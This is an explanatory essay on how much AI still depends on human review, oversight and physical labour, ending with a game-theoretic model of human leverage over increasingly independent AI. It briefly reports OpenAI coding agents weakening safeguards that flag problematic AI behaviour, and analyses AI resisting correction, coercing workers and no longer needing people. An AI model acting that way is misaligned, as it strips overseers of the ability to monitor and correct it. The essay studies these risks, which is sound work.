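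It may also get harder to tell when people stop adding anything to AI's work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

### More code than people can review

Studies of programmers usually compare the same people's work before and after they start using AI. This measures how much AI adds to their work, but it can also show where human work delays the rest.

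*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that developers have accepted. After ten months, output had nearly doubled, and the company's own labels attributed about 90 percent of pull requests to AI.

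Each reviewer now had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Within months, automated tools were reviewing more of them than people were, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. Yet developers did not have to undo or repair a larger share of the changes afterward. Perhaps much of the human review had added little, or perhaps the damage takes longer to appear, for instance if in two years nobody understands the code well enough to change it. The company did not let AI write and merge code without any human involvement, so the study's results fit either explanation.

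The gains were mostly in newer code and barely visible in the company's oldest code. He and his colleagues consider the company unusually favorable to AI because it paid for the tools without limits, and think the effects there are closer to an upper bound than an average.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a larger gap between activity and finished products in another 2026 study. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, so each release could involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. Human review and testing may have limited releases, as the weak-link models predict. But AI may also have made it easy to write code that nobody needed to release.

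On the code-sharing site GitHub, people often do not check AI's work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. People who took part in reviews often steered an agent instead of judging the code themselves. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for a project got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than its core members did.

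Reviewing AI's code can take people more work than reviewing code written by other people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were finding real problems, or that the agents were slow to understand what the reviewers wanted.

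### Agents waiting for people

Anthropic has studied its own workforce, which uses AI more heavily than almost any other. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026, the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. They describe human attention as the bottleneck. Even nontechnical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

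Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80 percent of session time waiting for a person. At that rate, an agent in a ten-hour session would work for two hours and wait for eight. Infinitely fast AI would cut the session only to eight hours, while removing the waits would cut it to two. The company therefore has a strong reason to find out which waits it needs.

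The waits alone do not show how much people contribute. An agent might be waiting for a decision that changes the whole project, or for permission that its user always gives. A better measure would be how often the user's answer changed what the agent did, and how often the change was an improvement.

As agents took over more of the work, employees spent more time managing them. The share of interactive sessions devoted to tasks such as monitoring agents rose from 10 to 22 percent. One team that used to write short texts for the company's website handed that job to AI and began writing prompts and tests for AI models instead.

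Beginners have done less well. Junior employees made up 27 percent of Anthropic's new technical hires in early 2025 and now make up 9 percent. Its hiring managers now give more weight to autonomy and judgment and less to technical expertise. Anthropic is not a typical employer, but interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models suggest a similar trend. According to Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), those companies reported few layoffs but less hiring, and often got the most value from AI by reorganizing jobs around it.

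### Automation and augmentation in everyday use

The Economic Index, a series of reports by Anthropic (2026), sorts conversations with Claude into automation and augmentation. In automation, the user hands over a task with little further input. In augmentation, the user works on it with Claude, for example by revising a draft, checking work or learning something. Vaccaro and colleagues use "augmentation" more narrowly, since the Index's definition describes how people behave, not whether they do better.

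| Date | Where people used Claude | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 report | Business use through the programming interface | 77% | not given |
| September 2025 report | Claude.ai, the consumer site | about 50% | not given |
| November 2025 | Claude.ai | 45% | 52% |
| February 2026 | Claude.ai | not given | 53% |

Augmentation hardly changed on Claude.ai over the winter, while automation fell sharply in business use. This may be partly because programmers moved much of their work from the website to Claude Code, a tool for agents, which changed the mix of tasks in each place. The 2025 report's figures come from Anthropic, the November figures from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*, and the February figure from PPC Land.

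The June edition of the Index has no new overall split, but it shows that human involvement depends a lot on the product. When people produced a blog post or article in ordinary chat or Cowork, another Claude product, the median conversation had 13 rounds. In Claude Code, the median session had a single human prompt. Anthropic (2026) also found that people stay more involved in work typical of better-paid jobs, taking about one and a half times as many turns as in work typical of the lowest-paid jobs.

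Someone who rewrites a draft thirteen times is involved in the work but may be making it worse, so comparing users gives more useful evidence of what people contribute. People who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was still 3 to 4 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task. If people added nothing, the success rate should not depend on who was using Claude. However, Claude judged which conversations had succeeded, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it before six months.

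### Ability or rules

People's contribution seems to end one task at a time. Agents at OpenAI can monitor most training runs but fail at most of the code for serving models. In chess, people still improved on programs in slow games after they had stopped helping much in faster ones. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, found that Claude does not yet handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US Labor Department's catalog (Fortune, 2026). In January, he had told Axios that human direction was worth most on the most complex tasks, because Claude struggled most with them (*Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026). By that reasoning, human direction will become less valuable as AI gets better at such tasks.

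The work left to people is increasingly checking results, choosing goals and taking responsibility. Many Claude users expect people to keep doing this work. When Anthropic asked them which of their tasks AI would never be able to do, they most often named work that requires judgment and an understanding of the situation. They know their own jobs well, but that doesn't give them special knowledge of what future AI will be able to do.

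Human checking will keep improving AI's work only where people catch errors that AI would miss, without spoiling too much that is right. The programming studies are discouraging, since people checked less as the volume of code grew. Human checks have a separate use when an AI might undermine its own supervision. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. A person can be a worse programmer than such an agent and still be a valuable check on it. This kind of check protects people, but it might not raise the AI's output and could well lower it.

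Choosing goals is different because people have some authority over what they want. An AI might predict someone's choice of house or medical treatment very accurately, but if the person disagrees, the prediction usually has to change. As long as AI works for people, at least some of its instructions have to come from them, even if an instruction that takes a minute to write leads to a month of work. An AI that pursued its own goals would not need those instructions.

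Responsibility may stay with people mainly because rules require it. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some work cannot be fully automated for legal, ethical or safety reasons. A doctor who signs off on an AI's diagnosis gives the patient someone to question, complain about or sue. This is useful even if the doctor never changes the diagnosis and so adds nothing to its accuracy.

A hospital could test whether its doctors' approval improves diagnoses by letting AI decide a random half of low-risk cases alone and comparing the results. If patients did equally well in both groups, the only reasons to keep a doctor in those cases would be the patients' own wishes or a rule requiring a doctor's approval. Such a rule might still be a good one and might last for decades. But AI's owners would then need doctors in those cases only for their permission, and a legislature could end that need without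 any further progress in AI.

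## What AI still needs people for physically

An AI system that no longer needed human judgment or a doctor's signature would still need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, all of which people supply. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the machinery that makes and powers their chips, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

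Nobody has worked out in detail how far AI is from no longer needing people. Cotra and Lee debate the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, where Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She would like someone to map the whole chain of production, record what people and robots do at each step, and track how the number of people shrinks.

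### From the mine to the data center

A rough version of that map is possible. The times in the last column are estimates based on typical stocks and repair intervals, because nobody has tested them.

| Link | What machines do | What people do | If people stopped work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | Drive trucks and trains at some large sites | Blast rock, refuel and repair equipment | Output ends within days; buyers have stocks for weeks or months |
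| Refined materials | Control furnaces and chemical plants | Test, clean and repair | Plants shut down within days |
| Chip-making machines | Cut and polish precision parts | Assemble, align and install | Nobody gets new machines; old ones run until they need service |
| Chip factories | Carry silicon wafers through hundreds of steps | Fix and readjust the equipment | Output falls within hours and probably ends within days |
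| Data centers | Assign work and route it around failed chips | Replace parts and cables | Most chips last for years if power and cooling do |
| Power | Balance supply and demand from second to second | Deliver fuel, repair lines, handle emergencies | Blackouts begin, probably within days |
| Cooling | Adjust pumps and fans | Treat water, change filters, stop leaks | Weeks or months with power, minutes without |
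| Transport | Plan routes and steer ships and planes for much of the way | Drive, load and repair | Most deliveries end the same day |

Without people, a data center would probably fail first from lack of power. Most have batteries that last minutes and diesel for a day or two. Solar panels and dams could produce electricity for much longer, but someone has to repair the lines and equipment that carry it.

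The chips would last longer. Meta reported in 2024 that 54 days of training on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions, nearly all of which software handled without much human help. Faulty chips or their memory caused about 220 of the interruptions. If each of those 220 faults had ruined a chip, about 9 percent of the chips would fail in a year, and half would be gone after a little more than seven years. Many such faults clear after a restart, so chips would actually be lost more slowly. With reliable power and cooling, a data center could run for years on its existing chips.

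Breakdowns further up the supply chain take longer to matter. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines that print the smallest features on advanced chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts. If ASML's staff stopped working permanently, people using AI might notice nothing for a year or more, because existing machines would keep printing chips until they needed service or spare parts.

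Chip factories are among the most automated workplaces, but restarting one is hard even with a full staff. Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, lost power in a winter storm in February 2021 and took more than a month to return to normal.

Even highly automated mines need people on site. Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains at its iron mines in Western Australia and supervises them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometers away. Crews at the mines still maintain the trucks, set explosives and deal with breakdowns.

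For now, AI's growth is raising the demand for physical work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports Goldman Sachs's estimate that construction jobs tied to data centers are 319,000 above trend in the United States. Goldman also counts 208,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI. The two figures measure different things, and many of the construction jobs will end once the data centers are built. But they show that the companies spending most on AI cannot yet expand it without hiring many people.

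### The last few percent

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, a study NASA ran in the summer of 1980, carefully examined closure, which is how much of its own needs an industrial system can supply. One of the study's teams designed a factory for the Moon that would start from a "seed" of about 100 tons and build copies of itself from lunar soil and sunlight.

The team asked whether such a factory could make every kind of part it needed, in sufficient quantity and fast enough. A factory that fails on any of the three has to import something. The team reviewed earlier research on manufacturing in space, which had concluded that some systems could supply 90 to 96 percent of their own materials. The rest were "vitamin parts", light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The team also considered information, so a factory that made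 all its own parts but took instructions from Earth would still be only partly closed.

Suppose a 100-ton factory can make 95 percent of a copy of itself, by weight, and has stored 35 tons of the vitamin parts it can't make. The first doubling uses 5 tons of them, the second 10 and the third 20. The factory has grown to 800 tons, but the storeroom is empty and growth stops. As the vitamin parts in use wear out, output falls until the factory produces nothing.

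If the factory could make 99 percent of a copy of itself, the same 35 tons of imported parts would last for five doublings, with 4 tons left over. Cutting imports by four-fifths allows only two more doublings, because each doubling needs twice as many imported parts as the one before. In both cases, the factory depends wholly on its supplier in the long run. A percentage by weight can also make this dependence look trivial, since the chips in a robot weigh almost nothing.

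Real industries can often design around a missing part, which the example assumes the factory can't do. Chip makers got about half of their purified neon from Ukraine until Russia's invasion in 2022 closed Ukraine's two main producers. They then drew on stocks, recycled more gas and found other suppliers. An AI economy could also leave out much of what today's economy makes, because it would need no farms, hospitals or clothing factories. It would need to make for itself only the goods that keep machines running, though that list is still very long.

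Another issue of Planned Obsolescence offers a way to describe the approach to full closure. Cotra observes that if people disappeared from any major sector of the economy, output would fall by 100 percent, and that this has always been true. Without tractors and other machines, farm yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent. Without farmers, the machines would stand idle. (For some power plants the fall would take weeks or months, so the claim needs a long enough period.)

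Cotra says AI reaches "adequacy" in a sector when machines can just barely keep it going without people. In Mohseni's terms, this is when AI's independence in that sector first rises above zero. At "parity", losing the machines would do as much damage as losing the people, and at "supremacy", output would rise if people left. Computer chess has reached supremacy, while the chain that produces AI has not yet reached adequacy. Cotra thinks AI research is much closer to adequacy, but warns that it will be hard to tell when it gets there, because nobody would hand research over to AI systems that could only just do it.

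### What robots can do

To close the chain, robots would have to do the jobs in the table's third column, most of which involve repairs, awkward spaces or unfamiliar faults. Robots were poor at nearly all of these jobs until the autumn of 2026, when they improved quickly.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. In a proof of concept, humanoid robots running it sorted loose metal brackets into containers on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The trials had a 96 percent success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). If that rate applies to each bracket, a kit of ten would be complete about two times in three, so somebody would have to check the kits. Repairing the robots is also much harder than sorting brackets.

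General-purpose language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and the next best model in 43.

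Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, which resembles factory work. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The failure with laundry matters outside the home because a machine's cables and hoses bend too, as cloth does.

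Real robots do less well than simulated ones, though the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. The robotics company XDOF has models control two-armed robots and attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41 percent, about twice the previous version's score two months earlier. It tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, a task earlier models had failed in all 143 attempts.

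Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, on five sets of robot tests, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, and then to 43 percent in three months. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it gains from interest in the subject, but it also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. An 80 percent success rate would be far too low for most repairs in a chip factory, where one mistake can ruin months of production.

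These results bear on a disagreement about whether robots' main weakness is their brains or their bodies. Cotra leans toward brains. Timothy B. Lee, a longtime reporter on self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks the bodies are also far behind, especially the hands, which have much less sense of touch than human ones. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected the first version of Astra to a cheap robot arm, which painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge by its fifth try. Because the arm was ordinary, the improvement must have come from the model. That supports Cotra, although painting needs little strength or endurance and does not test Lee's main concern.

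Lee worries most about upkeep. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. None of the tests above measures how long a robot lasts.

### How many robots

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots working in factories worldwide in 2024. Most do one job in one place, often with a person nearby to bring parts and clear jams. Humanoids could in principle take over that person's work, but they are much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025.

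If AI's supply chain needs 30 million people working eight-hour shifts, which is in the range of Cotra's guess, then 10 million robots working around the clock could replace them, provided the robots were as good as people at every task. If production doubled every year from 13,000 humanoids a year, manufacturers would have made 10 million in total by 2034. If it doubled every two years, they would reach that total in 2041.

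Both dates assume that the robots don't wear out. If each robot lasted ten years, a fleet of 10 million would need a million replacements a year. If each lasted three months, the fleet would need 40 million a year, and many of the robots would be building their own replacements. Lee accepts that one can extrapolate production once a product has started to spread, but points out that durability may improve on a different and less predictable schedule.

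### Robots that build robots

Production could grow much faster if robots built more robots. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate how fast in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. They assume that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, that robots can do all physical work, and that raw materials do not run short.

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method is to estimate how quickly existing factories could reproduce their own value. In 2022, American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that output went into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They think AI management could cut that time by a factor of two to four, but slow construction would lengthen it somewhat, so their final estimate is about a year.

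Their other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But building new factories costs more than using existing ones, and building them in weeks would cost far more still. Allowing for this and for savings on human office work, the estimate is again about a year. At one point the note gives "a few years" instead, which perhaps better reflects how uncertain the figure is. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

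The doublings would then speed up, because manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Let the first doubling take one year and let the growth rate double after every *k* doublings. The total time is then

*k* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2*k* years

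With *k* = 3, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and all the doublings together take six years. With *k* = 5, they take ten. The number of robots would mathematically become infinite at that point, but energy would stop the growth earlier. The note's estimate of the limit is about 100 trillion humanoids, if they used 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

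Davidson and Hadshar think doublings could eventually take days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. One version of their calculation gives less than a second, which mainly shows how little we can learn from such curves so far beyond the data. They also acknowledge that one slow-improving type of equipment could hold back everything else, which is the problem of closure again. If robots double every year but lithography machines double every five, robots can double only every five years too once the existing stock of chips runs out.

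These estimates start from the day when robots can do all physical work. They do not say when that day will come.

### Five years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

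Cotra expects AI to automate AI research first. The resulting systems would need far less data to learn new skills, including those of miners, electricians and chip technicians. She thinks the main remaining tasks would then be to deploy AI in enough places and build enough robots. She also expects companies in the AI supply chain to adopt automation within a couple of years of when it becomes possible, because they face little regulation and could sell far more chips than they can make.

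Lee's experience with delivery robots makes him doubt that the last step is so simple. Six years before the debate, he saw small wheeled robots delivering lunch on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. They needed no great technical breakthrough, and the company behind them has grown a lot, but they still aren't everywhere. Ten years before the debate, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 percent of situations correctly, but forecasters found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent.

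Lee also stresses tacit knowledge, the skill that workers have but have never written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on those skills before anyone vanishes, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could recover them through reading and a period of trial and error. The incentive to train AI is strongest in chip factories, where the profits are large. It is weaker for a small supplier of valves or solvents, whose work may be just as necessary but is hardly worth automating. Cotra expects robots with general skills to cover such jobs, much as language models learned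 many kinds of office work at once.

Even a very intelligent AI may learn some work slowly. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI often has to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organizations. If a fault appears once a year in a chip factory, an AI there can learn from it only once a year, unless it can simulate the fault or gather experience from many factories.

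The supply chain is also spread across the world. Lee imagines robots that do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile. Someone still has to be there for the other 1 percent, as they do for work on telephone poles, in forests and in crawl spaces. He expects specialized machines, each with a human helper, to be cheaper than humanoid robots for a long time, so he thinks people and robots will continue to complement each other.

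Cotra said she would push back her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated, but it has advanced instead. Lee said he would expect self-sufficiency sooner if cheap, reliable humanoids spread quickly, even with poor hands. Astra's results should change his view on skill a little, but they provide little evidence about cost or repairs. Ten years now looks more plausible than it would have a year ago, but it still requires fast progress in every link at once, and slow progress in any one of them would be enough to cause a long delay.

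AI might also stop needing people's physical help without humanoid robots. Cotra thinks a very capable AI might direct laboratory work to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves from common elements. Lee agrees that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way, though perhaps only after decades. He compares the problem to flight, where engineers have built airplanes that outperform birds in many respects but are nowhere near building a bird.

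### People as hands

AI may be able to replace workers' judgment long before robots can replace their bodies. Workers would wear a camera and an earpiece, and an AI would watch what they did and tell them what to do next. Warehouses have used a simple form of this for decades, with software telling workers through a headset which shelf to go to and how many items to take.

Davidson and Hadshar expect rapid industrial growth to begin with AI directing human workers, because this requires better AI but not better robots. They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold. AI guidance might double the average worker's output, better-run companies might triple output, and former office workers might double the number of people doing physical work. Together, these make a twelvefold increase, which they round down to ten.

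A comment on *The industrial explosion* relays researcher David Manheim's objection that the best workers may be many times better than average, so the note could greatly underestimate the gain. But instructions through an earpiece can pass on only some of what makes those workers good. They can specify which bolt a technician should loosen, but can't convey how a bolt feels just before it breaks. They also can't make people willing to take orders from a machine all day, and Lee hopes people would refuse.

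People would still be needed in this arrangement, but for their hands, eyes and ability to reach a broken pump. They would resemble the operators in Licklider's "humanly extended machines", except that they would fill physical gaps. The effect on pay is uncertain. Davidson and Hadshar think that wages for physical work might rise, but that an influx of office workers could hold them down. Pay might also become more equal, since workers would be easier to swap for one another if AI supplied the expertise.

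Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people such an economy would need. Cotra asks whether a few thousand could be enough if millions of robots did everything else. Lee thinks the number would be far larger, and at one point suggests tens of millions, because the odd jobs are spread over so many places. The number affects how much power those workers would have. Cotra worries that once only thousands or hundreds were needed, an AI could find enough people to coerce or persuade.

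Lee thinks AI could direct a whole society in this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. But the arrangement might end sooner because it would help robot makers collect data they are short of. The cameras and microphones that let an AI guide a worker also record how the person does the job, including the small corrections that textbooks don't mention.

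## Whether cooperation can outlast AI's need for people

Workers who do physical tasks for an AI have some power over it, because it loses output if they stop. Many people hope that something similar will keep AI good for people however capable it becomes. Mohseni calls this the hope for enduring mutualism and identifies several forms of it. Smith thinks people may keep well-paid work. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to stay subordinate because people set its goals. Hanson trusts laws that all sides accept. None of these hopes requires AI to care about people, and Mohseni argues that without such care they all fail once AI is capable enough.

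### The argument in four premises

1. Mutualism between people and AI lasts only as long as people are better off than they were before AI. This is true by definition.
2. People are better off than before AI only if they have enough leverage over AI or AI is well enough aligned with them. Mohseni proves this within a game-theoretic model.
3. As AI becomes more capable, people lose their leverage. This is an assumption.
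4. AI stays aligned only as long as something reliably sanctions misaligned versions of it. This is also a theorem in the model, and it applies if versions that keep more resources for themselves spread faster.

If all four hold, people cannot rely on being useful to a very capable AI. They need it to be aligned, and sanctions to keep it aligned. A sanction here is any loss that falls on a misaligned system, such as a fine, a loss of customers or a developer's decision to retire it.

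People can have leverage over AI by being able to withhold something it needs or to harm it. The model applies even without explicit negotiation, as long as each side's actions affect the other and the way they divide resources depends on what would happen if they stopped cooperating.

### How a peaceful bargain can leave people worse off

A party to a bargain will accept any deal that is better for it than its disagreement point, which is how well it would do if the bargaining broke down. When a shopkeeper pays a gang every month not to burn down the shop, both sides prefer the deal to a fire, but the shopkeeper would be better off if the gang had never existed.

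Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give an example of why people and AI might both prefer peace. Suppose a war between them would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each would expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would gain from any peaceful split that gave each more than 40 percent.

If AI were 99 percent likely to win, it would expect about 79 percent of all resources from fighting, and people would expect 0.8 percent. Both would still prefer a peaceful deal that gave people between 0.8 and 20.8 percent. But if AI had made resources five times as productive in human hands, people would need 20 percent to live as well as they did before AI. Nearly every peaceful deal would therefore leave them worse off than if AI had never existed.

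Bargaining between people and AI could break down without leading to war. An AI that outbid people for land and energy would still reduce what they had to fall back on, but if an AI left them alone, they would lose nothing by failing to agree.

### When exchange is enough

Mohseni's model divides a fixed stock of resources between people and AI. Its main terms are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
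| *x* | The share of resources that people get; AI gets the rest |
| *s* | How productive resources are in human hands, compared with 1 before AI |
| *x*ₕ | The share that makes people exactly as well off as before AI, equal to 1/*s* |
| θ | AI's independence, the fraction of its full output it could produce without people |
| κ | AI's capability, or how much of its goal it achieves with each unit of resources |
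| α | AI's alignment, the weight it gives to human well-being, from 0 to 1 |
| γ | The cost people can impose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of AI's full potential output |

Consider an AI that does not care about people at all, so α = 0, and that people cannot harm, so γ = 0. If it gives people a share *x* in return for their help, it produces κ(1 − *x*). If it keeps everything and does without their help, it produces κθ. It gains from the exchange only if

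κ(1 − *x*) > κθ, or *x* < 1 − θ

People gain only if *x* is larger than *x*ₕ. A deal that benefits both sides is therefore possible only if *x*ₕ is smaller than 1 − θ. (People also need some minimum share to keep working at all, which this example treats as negligible.)

With *s* = 5, *x*ₕ is 0.2, so exchange can work only while AI's independence is below 0.8. If AI could produce 70 percent of its full output alone, any human share between 20 and 30 percent would benefit both. If it could produce 85 percent alone, it would give people at most 15 percent of resources, which is less than the 20 percent they need.

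The condition does not depend on how capable the AI is. An AI that could reason better than any scientist but could not repair a power line would still have to pay people for repairs, while a less capable one with good enough robots might not. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI depends on people as well as how capable it is.

The condition also requires more than comparative advantage. People might always add something to what AI produces, in which case θ would never quite reach 1. But if they added 5 percent and needed 20 percent, an AI that did not care about them would not keep them as well off as before.

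Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Suppose AI could produce nothing without people but had all the bargaining power, which in the model covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. Suppose also that a breakdown would halve people's well-being from its pre-AI level of 0.63. AI could then hold them to 0.32, no better than a breakdown, by giving them less than 8 percent of resources when *s* = 5.

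Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values in the model. A mutually beneficial deal was possible in 62 percent of them, but an AI that did not care about people agreed to one in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges tested, so they are not probabilities. In a separate illustration, AI's independence and bargaining power rise together, and people need a third of the resources to be as well off as before. Exchange stops benefiting people when AI is about one-third independent, although a mutually beneficial deal remains possible until it is about two-thirds independent.

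### Does independence rise with capability?

The theorems show what would follow if people lost their leverage, but not whether they will lose it. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it gains independence and bargaining power, the harm people can do shrinks relative to what AI produces, and people have more to lose from a breakdown.

The assumption about independence matters most, and the evidence for it is mixed. Better AI models have made robots more capable within months. But AI still relies on people throughout its supply chain, and Cotra and Lee differ by decades on when it could sustain itself. Independence will probably rise with capability in the long run, but it could lag far behind, and people could keep benefiting from exchange in the meantime.

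The model also simplifies how people contribute. In the model, AI runs at full output if people get enough to keep working, and otherwise drops immediately to what it could produce alone. In practice, AI could replace some workers while still paying others, so people's leverage would probably decline one occupation at a time.

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* reaches a more hopeful result with a different model. It gives conditions under which relations between people and AI settle into a stable balance, and its simulations produce very little domination when governance is neither too weak nor too strong. But the model assumes reciprocal supply and demand, so each side continues to want what the other provides. It may describe well how governance could steady a partnership based on exchange, but be of little use for understanding one in which one side has stopped needing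 the other. The two models are compatible, since they differ mainly in their assumptions about AI's needs.

### How much a fully independent AI would have to care

At θ = 1, an AI that does not care about people is worse off if it leaves them anything. To keep them as well off as they were before AI, it would have to value their well-being for its own sake.

To calculate how much, suppose people hold exactly the share *x*ₕ and AI considers taking a little more from them. Each unit it takes adds κ to its own output, which counts with weight 1 − α. It also costs people *s*/e units of well-being, where e is about 2.718, and AI counts that loss with weight α. If AI has all the bargaining power, it leaves people at least this share only if α is at least

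κ / (κ + *s*/e)

With *s* = 5, *s*/e is about 1.84. The last column of the table gives a lower limit that Mohseni proves for any division of bargaining power.

| Capability κ | Alignment required if AI has all the bargaining power | Least that could be enough under any bargain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

These figures depend on the units used to measure AI's output. If the units were one-tenth the size, a κ of 1 would become 10 and the required alignment would rise from 0.35 to 0.84, though nothing about the AI had changed. An alignment of 0.84 therefore does not mean that an AI is 84 percent safe. The table does show that, in any fixed units, the required alignment approaches 1 as κ grows and *s* stays the same.

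That trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, that the value of an extra unit of resources to AI grows without limit relative to its value to people at their pre-AI level. The premise fails if AI makes resources more productive for people as quickly as for itself. If *s* and κ are equal and grow together, the required alignment stays at 0.73. If *s* is always five times κ, it stays at 0.35. In both cases, the share of resources needed to support people keeps shrinking and becomes very small.

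It is unclear which case is more realistic. Better technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs only up to a point. An AI with an open-ended goal could always use more resources, but one whose only goal was to prove a fixed list of theorems would eventually have enough. In Mohseni's tests, the required alignment was 0.9 or higher in 42 percent of cases when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and in none when it did not. The need for near-perfect alignment is therefore much less certain than the need for some alignment.

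Training might also teach an AI to care about the wrong thing. For example, it might learn to value people's reported satisfaction when only half of what that measures is real well-being. An AI with a nominal alignment of 0.9 would then behave as if its alignment were 0.82, slightly below the 0.84 required when κ is 10.

Even an AI with modest goals might not let people correct it, because a correction could stop it from achieving those goals. In one version of the model, people value control as much as consumption, and no amount of consumption makes up for losing all control. If people with full control had a 20 percent chance of correcting an AI that was otherwise achieving its goal completely, the AI would need an alignment of at least 0.29 to accept their control. If the chance were 80 percent, it would need at least 0.62, so better oversight requires an AI that cares more about the people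 overseeing it.

### Competition and scarce inputs

People might get a better deal if several AIs competed for their help. In Mohseni's model, the AIs bid against each other until the winner gains nothing from people's help, so people receive the full value of what they contribute, which is a 1 − θ share of all resources. If AI were 50 percent independent, people would get half, far more than the fifth they need when *s* = 5. If it were 90 percent independent, they would get only a tenth. Competition can get people more for their help, but it cannot increase AI's need for it. Copies of one model, or models owned by one company, might not compete at all.

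Competition among people has the opposite effect. If several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut each other's prices until the winning group does no better than it would without a deal, no matter how badly AI needs what they sell. ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, may therefore have more leverage than millions of warehouse workers, unless the workers bargain together.

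Control of a scarce input could protect a small group while everyone else lost out. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls what AI depends on. These people stay better off than before AI until AI is 92 percent independent, even if it does not care about them. For the rest to stay better off, alignment must be 0.81 when AI is 50 percent independent and 0.96 when it is 90 percent independent. The gap between the two groups at 50 percent comes entirely from assuming that the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown.

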